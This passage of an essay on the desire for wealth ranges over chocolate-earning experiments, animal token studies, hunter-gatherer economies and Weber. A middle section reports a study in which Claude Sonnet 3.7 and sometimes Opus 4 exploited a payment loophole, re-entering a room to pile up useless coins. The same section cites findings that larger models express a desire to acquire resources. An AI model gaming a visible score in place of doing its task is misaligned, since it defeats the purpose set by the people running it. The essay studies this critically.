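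Status is an unlikely explanation, because nobody was competing for a place in a ranking. Confusion is also unlikely, because the rule about leftovers was simple. Habit is much more plausible. Outside the laboratory, people can usually keep a surplus, and it is hard to know how much will be enough, so working until they are tired is often reasonable. The participants may have done the same in the experiment, where it made no sense. Some may also have pressed the key because they were bored, or because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

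Two further results suggest that the participants didn't simply like having chocolates. They accumulated less and were happier when the researchers prompted them to think about what would happen to their earnings, or stopped them from earning too much. Such a prompt would not deter Simmel's miser, who already knows he will never spend his money.

The surplus chocolates were hardly wealth, since their owners could not eat them all, trade them or keep them for later. The experiment shows that people can go on accumulating without wanting to own more. It is therefore risky to infer a love of money from a growing bank balance. Some of the people who broke their promise to retire once they had made a fortune may just have kept earning without wanting more money.

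### Testing for a wealth preference

Carroll explained why the very rich save by assuming that they like to hold wealth. The economists Gechert and Siebert looked for such a preference in a simple laboratory experiment in 2022. *Insatiable Wealth Preference* (Akesaka, Mikami and Ono, 2024) reports their conclusion that it may exist.

We could hardly conclude much more than that from a laboratory test. A player who finishes a saving game with money he could have spent to his advantage may like having it. He may also have misunderstood the rules, or have learned from his parents to always put something aside. Reminding players just before the last round that unspent money is about to become worthless would help to separate these explanations. Players who had misread the rules would then spend the money, and so would most of those saving out of habit, if they behave like the chocolate earners.

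Other economists start instead by assuming that people have a preference for wealth, then work out what follows. Their interest comes partly from Japan, where, as Akesaka and colleagues point out, households' consumption grew in line with their financial assets until the early 1990s, then slowed sharply while the assets kept growing. They explain this with an insatiable preference for wealth, meaning that another unit of wealth is always worth at least some fixed positive amount to a household, however much it has, while the value of another unit of consumption falls towards zero as consumption rises. They estimated from a national survey that Japanese households have such a preference.

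If this is right, wealth should become more unequal over time. Suppose that, as in Carroll's example, another unit of spending is worth 1/c² to someone who already spends c, but another unit of wealth is always worth 0.01. Everyone then does best by spending 10 and keeping the rest. A person who starts with 20 keeps 10, and a person who starts with 100 keeps 90, so the richer person goes from having five times as much as the other to having nine times as much.

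In *Wealth Preferences and Wealth Inequality*, Hanaki and Shimodaira (2024) tested this prediction by inducing a wealth preference in their participants. Experimenters usually induce a preference by choosing the formula that turns decisions into cash, so that people earn more when they do what the formula rewards. Inequality widened when the participants started far apart in wealth, but not when they started close together. The richer participants overspent by more than the poorer ones did.

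The example shows why this matters most when people start with similar amounts. The person who starts with 20 keeps 10. Someone who starts with 25 should keep 15, which is 50% more, but if he overspends by 4, he keeps only 11, and the gap between them shrinks from 5 to 1. Someone who starts with 100 can overspend by 20 and still keep 70, seven times as much as the person who started with 20.

The researchers gave participants a reason to care about wealth, so the experiment can't show whether people care about it without one. But it is useful evidence about mistakes, because participants who made them tended to hold too little wealth, whereas we might expect confused people to hoard. A researcher who finds people holding too much wealth in a laboratory therefore needs some further reason to attribute it to confusion.

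### Being ahead and feeling rich

Some economists suspect that people want wealth mainly to be ahead of others. Akesaka and colleagues describe one model in which people care about the difference between their own wealth and the average. If everyone has the same amount and it doubles, nobody is further ahead, and each person wants another pound as much as before. Such a desire can be impossible for a whole society to satisfy, even if any one member could satisfy it by getting far enough ahead.

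Hanaki and Shimodaira tried to provoke concerns about status by displaying participants' ranks in accumulated wealth. This had only a limited effect on how far inequality grew, which suggests that seeing a ranking isn't enough to make people pursue wealth. Status could still matter a good deal outside the experiment, because a rank among strangers in a laboratory is a weak substitute for one's standing among colleagues or relatives.

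A person can also enjoy being rich when nobody else knows about it. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this motive, which they call self-image, separately from social image, the desire to look rich to others. Keeping each participant's wealth secret in a test for a wealth preference removes only the social-image motive. A miser who dresses in rags can't be trying to look rich, but he may still think of himself as a success every time he checks his balance. If so, he wants wealth as a means to self-respect, and he might lose interest in it if he found self-respect elsewhere.

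### Chimpanzees with poker chips

Some of these explanations are easier to rule out in animals, since chimpanzees aren't taught to value thrift and don't see a balance as a measure of success. In *Effectiveness of Token-Rewards for Chimpanzees* (1936), the psychologist John Wolfe taught chimpanzees to put a poker chip into a machine that gave them a grape. They then learned to lift a weighted handle to earn chips, and worked nearly as hard for chips as for grapes. When chips of different colours bought different amounts, they preferred a chip worth two grapes to a chip worth one and had little interest in chips that bought nothing.

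This fits the first part of Mill's account of how people come to love money. A piece of plastic that had meant nothing to the chimpanzees became worth working for because of what it bought. Mill also thought that the love of money could outlast the desires that produced it. To show that kind of attachment, a chimpanzee would have to keep collecting chips long after they stopped buying anything. The chimpanzees' indifference to the worthless chips suggests that they wouldn't.

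The chimpanzees did save, in a modest way. If they could earn chips while the machine was out of reach, they kept the chips until they could use it. People in the life-cycle model do the same when they save for retirement, but over decades rather than minutes.

Capuchin monkeys seem to have done even less saving. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos gave them metal discs that they could trade with the experimenters for pieces of food. When one food became cheaper, the monkeys bought more of it, as shoppers do. They also chose between two traders who each handed over either one or two pieces of food, with equal probability. One trader began by showing the monkey one piece, and the other began by showing it two. The monkeys preferred the trader who showed one, though both gave one and a half pieces on average.

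This resembles loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. The researchers suggested that loss aversion may be innate, because the monkeys had so little experience of trade. But a trading experiment with Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania indicates that experience of markets affects it in people.

Santos later said in a public talk that her team had never found evidence of the monkeys saving. That may be because capuchins can't plan far enough ahead, but they also had little reason to save. The experimenters gave them new discs for each session, so a monkey that spent all its discs in one session would still have some to spend in the next.

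### Asking a language model what it wants

Language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers can find out what a particular model will choose by giving it choices, but they can't deduce this from theorems about agents with unknown goals.

The first experiments on language models relied on questions. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Ethan Perez and colleagues, included multiple-choice questions about whether a model wanted wealth, and reported that larger models were more likely to express a desire to acquire resources. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models tested are long out of date and a model neither gained nor gave up anything by saying it wanted wealth.

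Answers to such questionnaires can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave four models a 42-statement questionnaire on psychological well-being, scored from 42 to 294. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored about 178 on average. It scored 204 when also asked to put its answers in a code block, and 195 when told to assume a dislike of cats for the length of the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from 210 to 253 when it first had to judge whether a sad conversation between two fictional friends was suitable for a newspaper.

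The models' scores hardly varied as long as the wording stayed the same, even though a fresh copy of the model answered each statement without seeing the others, so the answers were not random. This consistency makes the problem worse in one way, because a researcher who used a single wording would find what looked like a stable trait, and a colleague who added a request about formatting would find a different one.

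### Four rooms and a pile of coins

In their main experiment, Tagliabue and Dung studied how models behave. They first asked three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, what they would most like to talk about. The first two often mentioned consciousness, while Sonnet 3.7 mentioned artificial intelligence and creativity. They then built a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters for the model to read and answer. The letters in one room were about that model's favourite topics. The letters in the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model.

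Each model first toured the rooms and then moved around freely. Some sessions had no coins. In others, once the model had read four letters, it received 200 coins and had to pay to enter rooms. The favourite topics cost 20 coins, the criticism cost 2, and each of the other rooms cost 10. In a third set of sessions, the model started with no coins and earned some each time it entered a room. The criticism paid 20 coins, the favourite topics paid 2, and the other rooms paid 10. Each model had ten sessions of each kind.

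| Model | Letters on favourite topics, no coins | When they cost most | When they paid least | Coins at the end of paid sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% | 42 to 306 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% | 92 to 1,162 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% | 590 to 1,842 |

A model with no preference among the four rooms would read about 25 per cent of its letters in each. Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured their own topics, but Sonnet 3.7 did not. When the rooms paid coins, Opus 4 still read slightly more letters on its favourite topics than letters of criticism. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 switched to the criticism, and Sonnet 3.7 read more than twice as many letters there as in its supposedly favourite room.

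Sonnet 3.7 also found that it could collect coins without reading anything, because it was paid for entering the room. It ended with an average of 1,150 coins in ten-minute sessions, while the other models had twenty minutes. At 20 coins an entry, that takes at least 57 entries, but it read only about 12 letters. Sonnet 4 averaged 324 coins, but most of them came from two sessions, and it averaged 136 in the other eight.

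Opus 4 sometimes exploited the same loophole, going in and out of the criticism room to collect coins before moving on to another room. In one session it stayed in the hallway instead and wrote, "I need to resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins by revisiting rooms". People have written a great deal about greed and temptation, and a model trained on their writing can produce such sentences whether or not it is experiencing anything like an inner struggle.

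### What the coins were for

The researchers never told the models what the coins were for. In the paid sessions the coins could not buy anything, so a model with 1,842 of them had no more options than a model with none. An agent that wants resources for what they make possible would have had no reason to collect them, except that it might reasonably have guessed they would be useful later. People would probably guess the same if a stranger started handing them tokens.

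Confusion is a plausible explanation for Sonnet 3.7's behaviour. In the sessions without coins, it usually stopped exploring after a few minutes and kept announcing that it had answered every letter, although most of the 80 were unread. In the paid sessions it also seemed to treat the letters as finished, but it kept going in and out of the best-paid room. So it may have been stuck in a loop both times, and the loop in the paid sessions happened to earn coins. However, it described its behaviour as a successful strategy for accumulating coins, which fits a tendency to maximise any score it can see.

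The sessions in which rooms cost money are just as hard to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that economic theory predicts very few visits to a room that costs ten times as much as another, so they treat a share of about 25 per cent as a sign of a strong preference. But this doesn't follow, because coins weren't scarce. A model had 200 coins, and by paying 20 once it could read all 20 letters on its favourite topics, at one coin a letter.

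The models finished those sessions with most of their coins unspent. Sonnet 3.7 had 173 left on average and Sonnet 4 had 130, while Opus 4 averaged 154 in the eight sessions with a recorded balance. This may partly reflect confusion rather than the thrift it would suggest in a person. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, and Sonnet 4 failed to understand that one payment let it go on reading.

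The same coins still affected the three models very differently. Tagliabue and Dung think this counts against the idea that the task was only about maximising coins, because then all three should have behaved alike. That is a fair point, but models can also differ in how well they understand a task. With only three models from one company, the experiment can't show which differences in training were responsible.

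### How good ten pounds would feel

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They wanted to know how a model converts amounts of money into stated feelings, and whether its choices follow the same pattern. They don't take the ratings as evidence that models feel anything.

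When each sum came in a separate prompt, the ratings rose very slowly with the amount. Marks and Vollberg described them with a power function, in which the rating is proportional to the sum raised to an exponent. An exponent below 1 means that each extra pound adds less to the rating than the one before. In the two models they studied most closely, the exponent was between 0.16 and 0.20, so a £10 win got only about one and a half times the rating of a £1 win.

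They then gave the same two models all the sums in one list. The exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and a £10 win got between seven and ten times the rating of a £1 win. When a model had its own earlier ratings but not the whole list, the exponents were between these values and the earlier ones.

The same language model can look like one of Bernoulli's gamblers, who value extra money much less as they get richer, or like a firm that values every pound equally, depending on whether the prompt presents the sums separately or side by side. People's judgements also change when they compare things directly. But a person's attitude to money also affects what they do when nobody is asking about it, and it is much less clear that a model has any attitude apart from its answers.

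The ratings also predicted the models' choices poorly. In separate prompts, eight of the nine models that had been through the usual further training rated gains more strongly than equal losses. But this difference largely disappeared when models chose between a gamble and a sure sum. Most usually took whichever was worth more on average, and the sure sum if the two were equal. When people choose, they typically give a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain. The models gave losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times the weight of equal gains, so the capuchins may be more like people on this measure than the models are.

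### Risk aversion in twelve models

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied larger decisions by asking twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios. The portfolios were described only by their average return and standard deviation, which measures how far returns tend to stray from the average. The models had to answer with only the letter A or B, without reasoning first.

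A language model scores every possible next word or symbol and uses the scores to select what to write. For seven models whose inner workings are public, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for "A" and "B" directly. These scores show how strongly a model favours one option, which a researcher can't see in a person. For the other five, which included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly had to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

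The formula V = μ − β(σ² + μ²) summarises each model's choices, where μ is the average return in per cent and σ is the standard deviation. A model with β equal to zero chooses by average return alone, and a model with a higher β gives up more return to avoid risk. β was above zero in all twelve models, but it varied almost fourfold, from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3.

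Suppose portfolio A returns 6 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 20, and portfolio B returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. Qwen 3 should favour B, because A scores about 4.7 for that model and B about 7.8. Ministral 3 should favour A, which scores about 1.0, while B scores about −3.6. A customer who asked for help with her savings could therefore end up with either portfolio, depending on which company's model she used.

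Risk aversion is not the same as wanting little money. Alaoui and Penta showed that we can't tell from someone's choices between gambles for money whether they dislike risk itself or value each extra pound less than the last. In Buchanan and Foster's formula, the value of a guaranteed return peaks at 1/(2β) and then falls, which implies that Ministral 3 would prefer a return of 44 per cent to one of 60 per cent. This doesn't show that Ministral 3 has a satiable goal, because the portfolios in the study had average returns of at most 18 per cent, and the formula only approximates choices in that range.

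### What a third option can change

The models were very consistent in some respects. All twelve preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and they rarely made circular choices, such as favouring A over B, B over C and C over A.

But they were also sensitive to irrelevant details, such as whether a portfolio was labelled A or B. When A and B were the same portfolio, an unbiased model would choose each letter half the time, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet and several others chose the same letter almost every time. This bias is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can also decide a close choice between different ones. Buchanan and Foster therefore had to ask each question twice, with the letters swapped, to separate a model's preference between the portfolios from its bias towards a letter.

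Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two should not affect the choice between them, but it did in every model, by very different amounts. In Google's Gemma 4, the average effect was a roughly fifteenfold change, up or down, in the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. People's choices also shift when someone adds a bad option, so this doesn't make models uniquely irrational. But it means that a measured level of risk aversion depends partly on which options the question includes.

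Buchanan and Foster also showed that they could set a model's β through training. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B), which had a β of about 0.009, and trained two copies further, with target values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolios that the copies had not seen in training, their β values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. In the example above, the original model should choose the safer portfolio, and both copies should choose the riskier one. Each copy took less than three hours to train.

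A company can give a model a new attitude to risk in an afternoon, but it is hard to imagine doing the same to a person. Cronqvist and Siegel found that even upbringing had no detectable effect on how Swedish twins saved by the age of 40. If every model turns out to be cautious, that may reflect how companies train them, or the text they learn from, more than what intelligent agents in general want. The experiment covered only single-step portfolio choices, so it doesn't show whether the new attitude would persist when a model thinks at length or makes other kinds of decision.

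### Choices with something at stake

None of the money in these experiments belonged to the models, although Buchanan and Foster's prompt mentioned "your annual financial portfolio". When AI agents handle real money, it belongs to someone else. Marks and Vollberg note that the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them. Such an agent's caution matters a great deal to the customer, who gets the profits, but the agent can be excellent at making money without having any use for it.

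In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had twenty models choose between pairs of tasks and then start work on the one they had picked, to give them a stake in their decisions. The models were more likely to choose the short version of a job if it was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed this tendency more strongly. When choosing between questions to answer, nearly all the models preferred those that called for the kind of thing they write when left to themselves.

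A model is more likely to value these than a number on a screen. They also suggest a better experiment with coins. Tagliabue and Dung let models spend coins in some sessions and earn them in others, but never both in one session. If a model could earn coins by alphabetising lists and spend them on questions it prefers, its position would be much like that of Wolfe's chimpanzees, and we could see whether it stopped earning once it had enough for the time remaining. The result is hard to guess. Wang and colleagues mention an attempt to get models to work harder by appealing to their preferences, which had no reliable effect.

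### Accumulating without use

Hsee's participants and Sonnet 3.7 both went on collecting things they could not use, but we know much more about the people. They had said how many chocolates they expected to eat, so we can tell when they collected more than that. They also gave up pleasant music for an unpleasant noise to collect them. Sonnet 3.7 had no use for its coins, so no particular number counted as enough. It had also shown no preference among the rooms when there were no coins, so as far as the researchers could measure, it gave up nothing by going in and out of one of them. The two models with clear favourites among the rooms usually collected far fewer coins.

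We would expect that pattern if accumulation depends on what an agent has to give up, but three models are too few to establish this. A simple check would be to give a model the reminder that worked on people, that its coins will be worthless when the session ends. If it then went back to the letters, it had probably been accumulating coins because it predicted they would be useful. If it kept accumulating coins, a loop or a trained habit of raising scores would be a more likely explanation.

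The animals collected only what they could spend, but unlike the people with chocolates, they still wanted the food their tokens bought. A fairer comparison would let a chimpanzee eat grapes until it refused the next one, then see whether it still lifted the handle for chips. If it did, it might be saving for the next day's hunger, so the experimenter would have to find a way to teach it that the chips would be worthless by morning.

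## What counts as wealth in different societies

Hsee's participants kept earning chocolates that they could not take home. Nomadic hunter-gatherers are less restricted, but they have to carry whatever they want to keep, and many own very little. Anthropologists have argued for sixty years about whether they want more than they have.

### Camps where nobody keeps two knives

The Hadza, who hunt and gather around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania, live in camps of about thirty people and move every four to six weeks, when they have used up the food nearby. Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues explain in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2014) that the Hadza share food almost evenly around the camp and don't store any. They own little besides clothes, knives, bows and arrows. If someone has two knives, people who have fewer will demand one of them, so the economy works roughly as if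 there were a tax of nearly 100 per cent.

James Woodburn, an anthropologist who studied the Hadza, distinguished societies by how long people wait for the results of their work. He set out this idea in "Egalitarian societies" (1982), which ASA's obituary, *James Woodburn (1934–2022)*, describes as his most influential paper. In an immediate-return society, people look for food and eat it the same day or soon after. In a delayed-return society, they build boats, keep bees or plant fields, and wait months or years to get anything back. Someone who has spent a winter building a boat needs other people to accept that it is his. P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* adds that the wait leads to political inequality, because somebody needs the authority to assign the work and control what it produces.

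In an immediate-return society, people who have less than their neighbours demand a share, sometimes loudly. A hunter who has had a run of success may stop hunting for a while so that others don't suspect him of trying to raise his standing. A man who wanted to get rich in such a society would have very little chance, whatever his character.

### Wanting little or getting little

*The Original Affluent Society*, the opening chapter of the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins's 1972 book *Stone Age Economics*, argues that people can satisfy their wants "either by producing much or desiring little". Sahlins thought hunter-gatherers were affluent because they desired little.

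Sahlins gives examples of people who had little use for possessions. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari Desert, a woman had a dozen or so ostrich eggshells for carrying water, and that was all she could carry. The writer Laurens van der Post wanted to give some Kalahari friends farewell presents, but nearly everything he thought of would have weighed them down. The Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego dragged new clothes through the mud and left them to the dogs. Sahlins thought these people had never developed a desire for more, so they had none to hold back.

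Sahlins made a similar argument about food. In 1948, researchers recorded how two groups of Aboriginal Australians in Arnhem Land spent their days. Adults took four or five hours a day to get and prepare food, and often rested the day after a good catch. One man, Wilira, repaired spears and made pipes but spent most of his time talking, eating and sleeping. Sahlins concluded that these people had limited objectives and stopped working once they had met them, though he admitted serious reservations about such a short study.

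Kaplan's *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* shows that the reservations should have been greater. One group consisted of nine adults with no children to feed, whom the researchers had picked up at a mission station and persuaded to live off the land. On the fifth day, several of the men were so tired of the food that they walked to a settlement to buy flour and rice.

Richard Lee studied the !Kung in 1964 and estimated that adults spent about 20 hours a week getting food. When he later added making tools, preparing food, fetching water and other chores, the total rose to 44.5 hours for men and 40.1 for women. The !Kung may still have had more free time than people in industrial societies, who, as Lee pointed out, do their housework on top of a paid job. However, Lee watched the !Kung for only four weeks, just before the leanest months of the year.

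The !Kung were often hungry. The demographer Nancy Howell, who spent two years with them, wrote that they were very thin and complained of hunger in every season. About half of their children died. *!Kung nutritional status and the original "affluent society"*, a later analysis of the 1960s data, found that their nutrition and health were precarious at best. Sahlins was therefore wrong to treat food like eggshells, as something the !Kung had as much of as they wanted.

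Kaplan's best criticism is that Sahlins had little direct evidence of what people wanted, and inferred that their wants were limited because they worked less than they could have. People also stop work for other reasons, and an observer who only counted hours would record that time as leisure. The G/wi, who also live in the Kalahari, rest in the shade from about ten until four because the sand can reach 72°C and they might die of heatstroke. In another part of the desert in 1974, storms and heavy rain ruined the nut crop and scattered the game, and the !Kung there sat and chatted because they could find nothing worth hunting or gathering.

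### Biscuits and lighters

Apicella and colleagues tested the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to value something more once they own it. This is narrower than the desire for wealth. In a well-known experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although people given a free choice split evenly between the two. Since chance decided who got which item, about half of each group should have wanted to swap if ownership made no difference.

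The researchers ran a similar test with 91 Hadza adults. Each person received a packet of biscuits and could exchange it for a different packet, then received a lighter and could exchange it for another. *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2013) describes how Apicella met participants privately on her last day in each camp, when visitors normally give presents.

Forty-five of the participants lived in remote camps. The other 46 lived near the village of Mangola, where 10 to 20 cars of tourists came each week in the high season to watch hunts and buy bows. People in the remote camps swapped 53 per cent of the time, close to what we would expect if they had no attachment to what they had just received. People near Mangola swapped only 25 per cent of the time.

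Apicella and colleagues think it unlikely that people who were already attached to their possessions had moved towards the tourists, because nearly all of them would have had to move. They also found that, among the people they compared, only 3.8 per cent of friendships and other ties linked the camps near Mangola with those on the far side of the lake. Within each area, distance from the village made no difference, though it probably would have if people had been gradually moving towards it.

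The researchers warn against concluding that markets teach people to hold on to their property. The Hadza near Mangola had bought and sold things, but they had also worked for pay, seen new goods and watched how Westerners treated one another, and they came from only three camps. Also, a man who keeps the lighter he was given may not want a second one.

The result suggests that attachment to a new possession is not a fixed part of human nature. This makes the apparent loss aversion of capuchin monkeys harder to interpret, because experimenters had trained the monkeys to trade. Apicella and colleagues suggest that the training may have produced the bias. Alternatively, the bias may be very old, and something about life in a remote Hadza camp may suppress it.

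### Strength, friends and cattle

In *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (2009), Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues counted as wealth anything about a household that helps it to live well. They distinguished material wealth, such as land and livestock, from bodily wealth, such as strength and skill, and relational wealth, such as the people who will share food or take one's side in a fight. This is broader than the usual meaning of the word because it includes things that people cannot sell or leave in a will, such as a strong grip. By this definition, a Hadza woman who owns almost nothing may still be better placed than her neighbours if she has more bodily or relational wealth.

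The researchers had data on 21 societies, including hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, herders in Chad and farmers in early modern England. They weighted each kind of wealth by asking the ethnographers who knew each society how much better off a household would be with 1 per cent more of it. The table gives the average weights, along with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 if one household has everything.

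| Way of making a living | Weight of bodily wealth | Weight of relational wealth | Weight of material wealth | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Gardening without ploughs | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Herding | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Farming | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

These weights are expert judgements, not measurements. The researchers also estimated the weight of material wealth from older data on other societies and got 0.23 for gardeners, 0.57 for farmers and 0.84 for herders, an even wider spread.

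They then measured how closely children's wealth follows their parents', using β, the share of the parents' advantage that passes on. A child's expected log wealth is β times the parents' log wealth plus (1 − β) times the average log wealth. β averaged 0.66 for livestock and 0.17 for success in hunting. If a couple own ten times as much livestock as is typical, we should expect their children to own about 4.6 times as much as is typical and their grandchildren about 2.7 times. If they are ten times as successful at hunting as is typical, we should expect their children to be about 1.5 times as successful and their grandchildren to be hardly more successful than is typical.

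The effects of luck therefore last longer among herders. If each generation's good and bad luck adds an amount s to inequality, measured as the variance of the logarithm of wealth, inequality eventually settles at s/(1 − β²). That is 77 per cent more than if every generation started afresh when β is 0.66, but only 3 per cent more when β is 0.17.

Herds are easy to pass on. Borgerhoff Mulder (2010) adds that herding families tend to marry and work with families of similar wealth, and that large herds may be easier to raise and defend. But Smith, Hill and colleagues found in *Wealth transmission and inequality among hunter-gatherers* that even foragers pass on wealth to a low or moderate degree. In foraging and gardening societies, a child of parents in the richest tenth is over three times as likely to end up in that tenth as a child of parents in the poorest tenth. The figure is about eleven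 times among farmers and over twenty among herders.

Gardeners wait months for their crops, yet they are about as equal as hunter-gatherers, which suggests that a delay between work and its results isn't enough to produce inequality. The researchers think ownership of land and livestock matters more. Gardeners usually have plenty of land and are limited by how much work they can do.

Kaplan asks why lunch with a client counts as work but a walk to another camp to see a relative does not. For a !Kung woman, the walk may be a more sensible way to build wealth than acquiring more possessions. A relative who lives near water may save her life in a drought, while a tenth blanket would only slow her down when she travels.

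### Wealth in people

In parts of Africa where land was plentiful and workers were scarce, powerful men used much of what they had to gain wives, children, clients and slaves. Historians call this "wealth in people". The anthropologist Jane Guyer, in *Wealth in People and Self-Realization in Equatorial Africa* (1993), argued that counting followers misses much of what made them valuable. Two years later, she and Samuel Eno Belinga developed the idea in *Wealth in People as Wealth in Knowledge*. A leader wanted people who knew different things, such as how to smelt iron, heal the sick or settle a quarrel. A leader with thirty hunters and no healer might value one healer above ten additional hunters.

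Such a leader may have cared a great deal about wealth but held it in a form that a European visitor didn't count, so a visitor who saw him give away cloth and food might have thought he didn't care about it. Wealth in this form was also risky, because followers can leave, and a healer who dies takes her knowledge with her unless she has taught someone.

When wealth includes people, not everyone sees it the same way. A slave was part of his owner's wealth, but unlike a coin, he had his own view of being owned, and for him it was a disaster.

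### Yams that could not buy a cow

Paul Bohannan described a different limit on wealth in *Some Principles of Exchange and Investment among the Tiv* (1955). He reported that the Tiv, farmers in central Nigeria, divided valuable things into three ranked groups, or spheres of exchange. The lowest included yams, grain, chickens, goats and cooking pots. The next included cattle, slaves, brass rods, ritual offices and a white cloth called *tugudu*. The highest consisted of rights over people, especially the women whom families exchanged as wives.

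People traded freely within a group of goods. A man could swap yams for a pot, and neither side gained any honour by it. But if he exchanged food for brass rods, or brass rods for a wife, others admired him. They looked down on someone who made the reverse exchange, unless he was desperate. A man with a barn full of yams was therefore secure against hunger but could not count on buying a cow.

In Menger's theory, money spreads because sellers of every kind of good will take it. Brass rods worked a little like money for prestigious goods, but according to Bohannan they could not buy everything. The British colonial government demanded taxes in coin and in 1927 abolished the exchange of women in marriage, after which men paid for marriages with money. Bohannan thought that coins, which could buy both yams and cattle, had broken down the old divisions between kinds of goods.

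The divisions may never have been so firm. The historian David Dorward argued in *Precolonial Tiv Trade and Cloth Currency* (1976) that the Tiv sold cloth to their neighbours and used it as a general currency before the British arrived. Guyer, in *Marginal Gains* (2004), also placed the Tiv within trading networks that reached far beyond them. Bohannan did his fieldwork around 1950, when coins had been in use for decades, so he had to rely partly on what people remembered, and people who describe the past often describe how others ought to have behaved.

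The criticism is compatible with the ranking being real. Bohannan himself reported that people traded between the groups and gained respect when they traded upwards. People can have strong views about which exchanges are honourable and still make many that are not. For example, many people today would be ashamed to sell a grandfather's war medal, but dealers can easily buy such medals.

### The rent jar

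The sociologist Viviana Zelizer found similar divisions within money. In *The Social Meaning of Money* (1994), she studied American households between the 1870s and the 1930s. Families sorted identical dollars into jars and envelopes for rent, coal or church, and disliked taking from one to pay for another. The rules also differed for husbands and wives. A husband could spend his pocket money as he liked, but if his wife saved a little of the housekeeping money, courts often held that the savings belonged to him.

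The source of money can matter to people as much as its purpose, even though money from different sources can buy the same things. Zelizer cites a study of prostitutes in Oslo in the 1980s who carefully budgeted their welfare payments for rent and bills but quickly spent their earnings from prostitution on drugs, alcohol and clothes.

An economist might reply that the jars are only a tool for self-control. A couple who fear they will spend the rent on drink may put it in a separate jar, just as a dieter keeps biscuits out of the house. That would explain why they separate the money, but not why a woman would treat an inheritance from her mother more seriously than a lottery win of the same size. Either way, we can't assume that another dollar has a single value to a household, even at one moment, because its value may depend on which jar it goes into.

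### A duty to accumulate

Max Weber argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05) that some Protestants came to see accumulating wealth as a duty. He contrasted them with a farm worker who was paid one mark per acre and mowed two and a half acres a day, earning 2.50 marks. When his employer raised the rate to 1.25 marks per acre, he could have earned 3.75 marks by mowing three acres. Instead, he mowed two and earned the same 2.50 marks as before.

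Weber thought that most people had behaved like this for most of history and that religion helped to change them. Luther taught that ordinary work was a calling from God. Calvin's followers believed that God had already decided whom to save and that nothing they did could alter it. This was hard to bear, so their pastors told them to be confident and work hard, and many came to see success in their work as a sign that they were among the saved. Their religion also condemned luxury, so those who earned a lot had little choice but to save or invest it. Weber thought later generations kept working and saving in this way after they had lost the faith.

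On Weber's account, a merchant can keep accumulating money because he would feel guilty if he stopped, even if he never comes to enjoy having it the way Mill's lover of money does. But the mower is weaker evidence than Weber supposed. At the higher rate he could earn his usual wage by mowing half an acre less, and he may have preferred rest to more money. A surgeon who drops a shift after a pay rise makes the same choice, and people don't attribute it to her religion.

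In *Was Weber Wrong?* (2009), the economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann proposed another explanation of why Protestant regions were richer. Luther wanted everyone to read the Bible, so Protestants built schools and taught their children to read, and literacy also made them better at many jobs. Becker and Woessmann tested this with data on 452 Prussian counties in the late nineteenth century.

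Protestant counties were richer and more literate, but prosperity might have led people to become Protestant. To deal with this, Becker and Woessmann used each county's distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught. His ideas had spread outwards from there, so nearby counties were more likely to be Protestant, and the researchers argued that distance had no other effect on how rich a county became. They found that Protestantism raised prosperity, and that higher literacy could account for most of the difference.

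This is good evidence that Protestants could get richer without caring more about wealth. It is weaker evidence that they didn't care more, because a county's tax receipts don't measure whether its merchants felt guilty about resting. Also, most Prussian Protestants followed Luther's tradition, while Weber's argument mainly concerned Calvinists and similar groups. A literate Calvinist might have had a better job and also felt guilty about spending his earnings.

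### When people can keep more

Foragers' circumstances can change within a lifetime, and their possessions have changed with them. Kaplan quotes the anthropologist Jon Altman, who found that hunter-gatherers in the Australian community of Momega had an apparently insatiable demand for shotguns, vehicles, televisions and video recorders. A truck can carry what a person can't, so this demand fits Sahlins's remark that movement makes property a burden much better than it fits the idea that hunter-gatherers never developed a desire for more. Some Hadza near Mangola now make more bows than they need and sell the rest to tourists.

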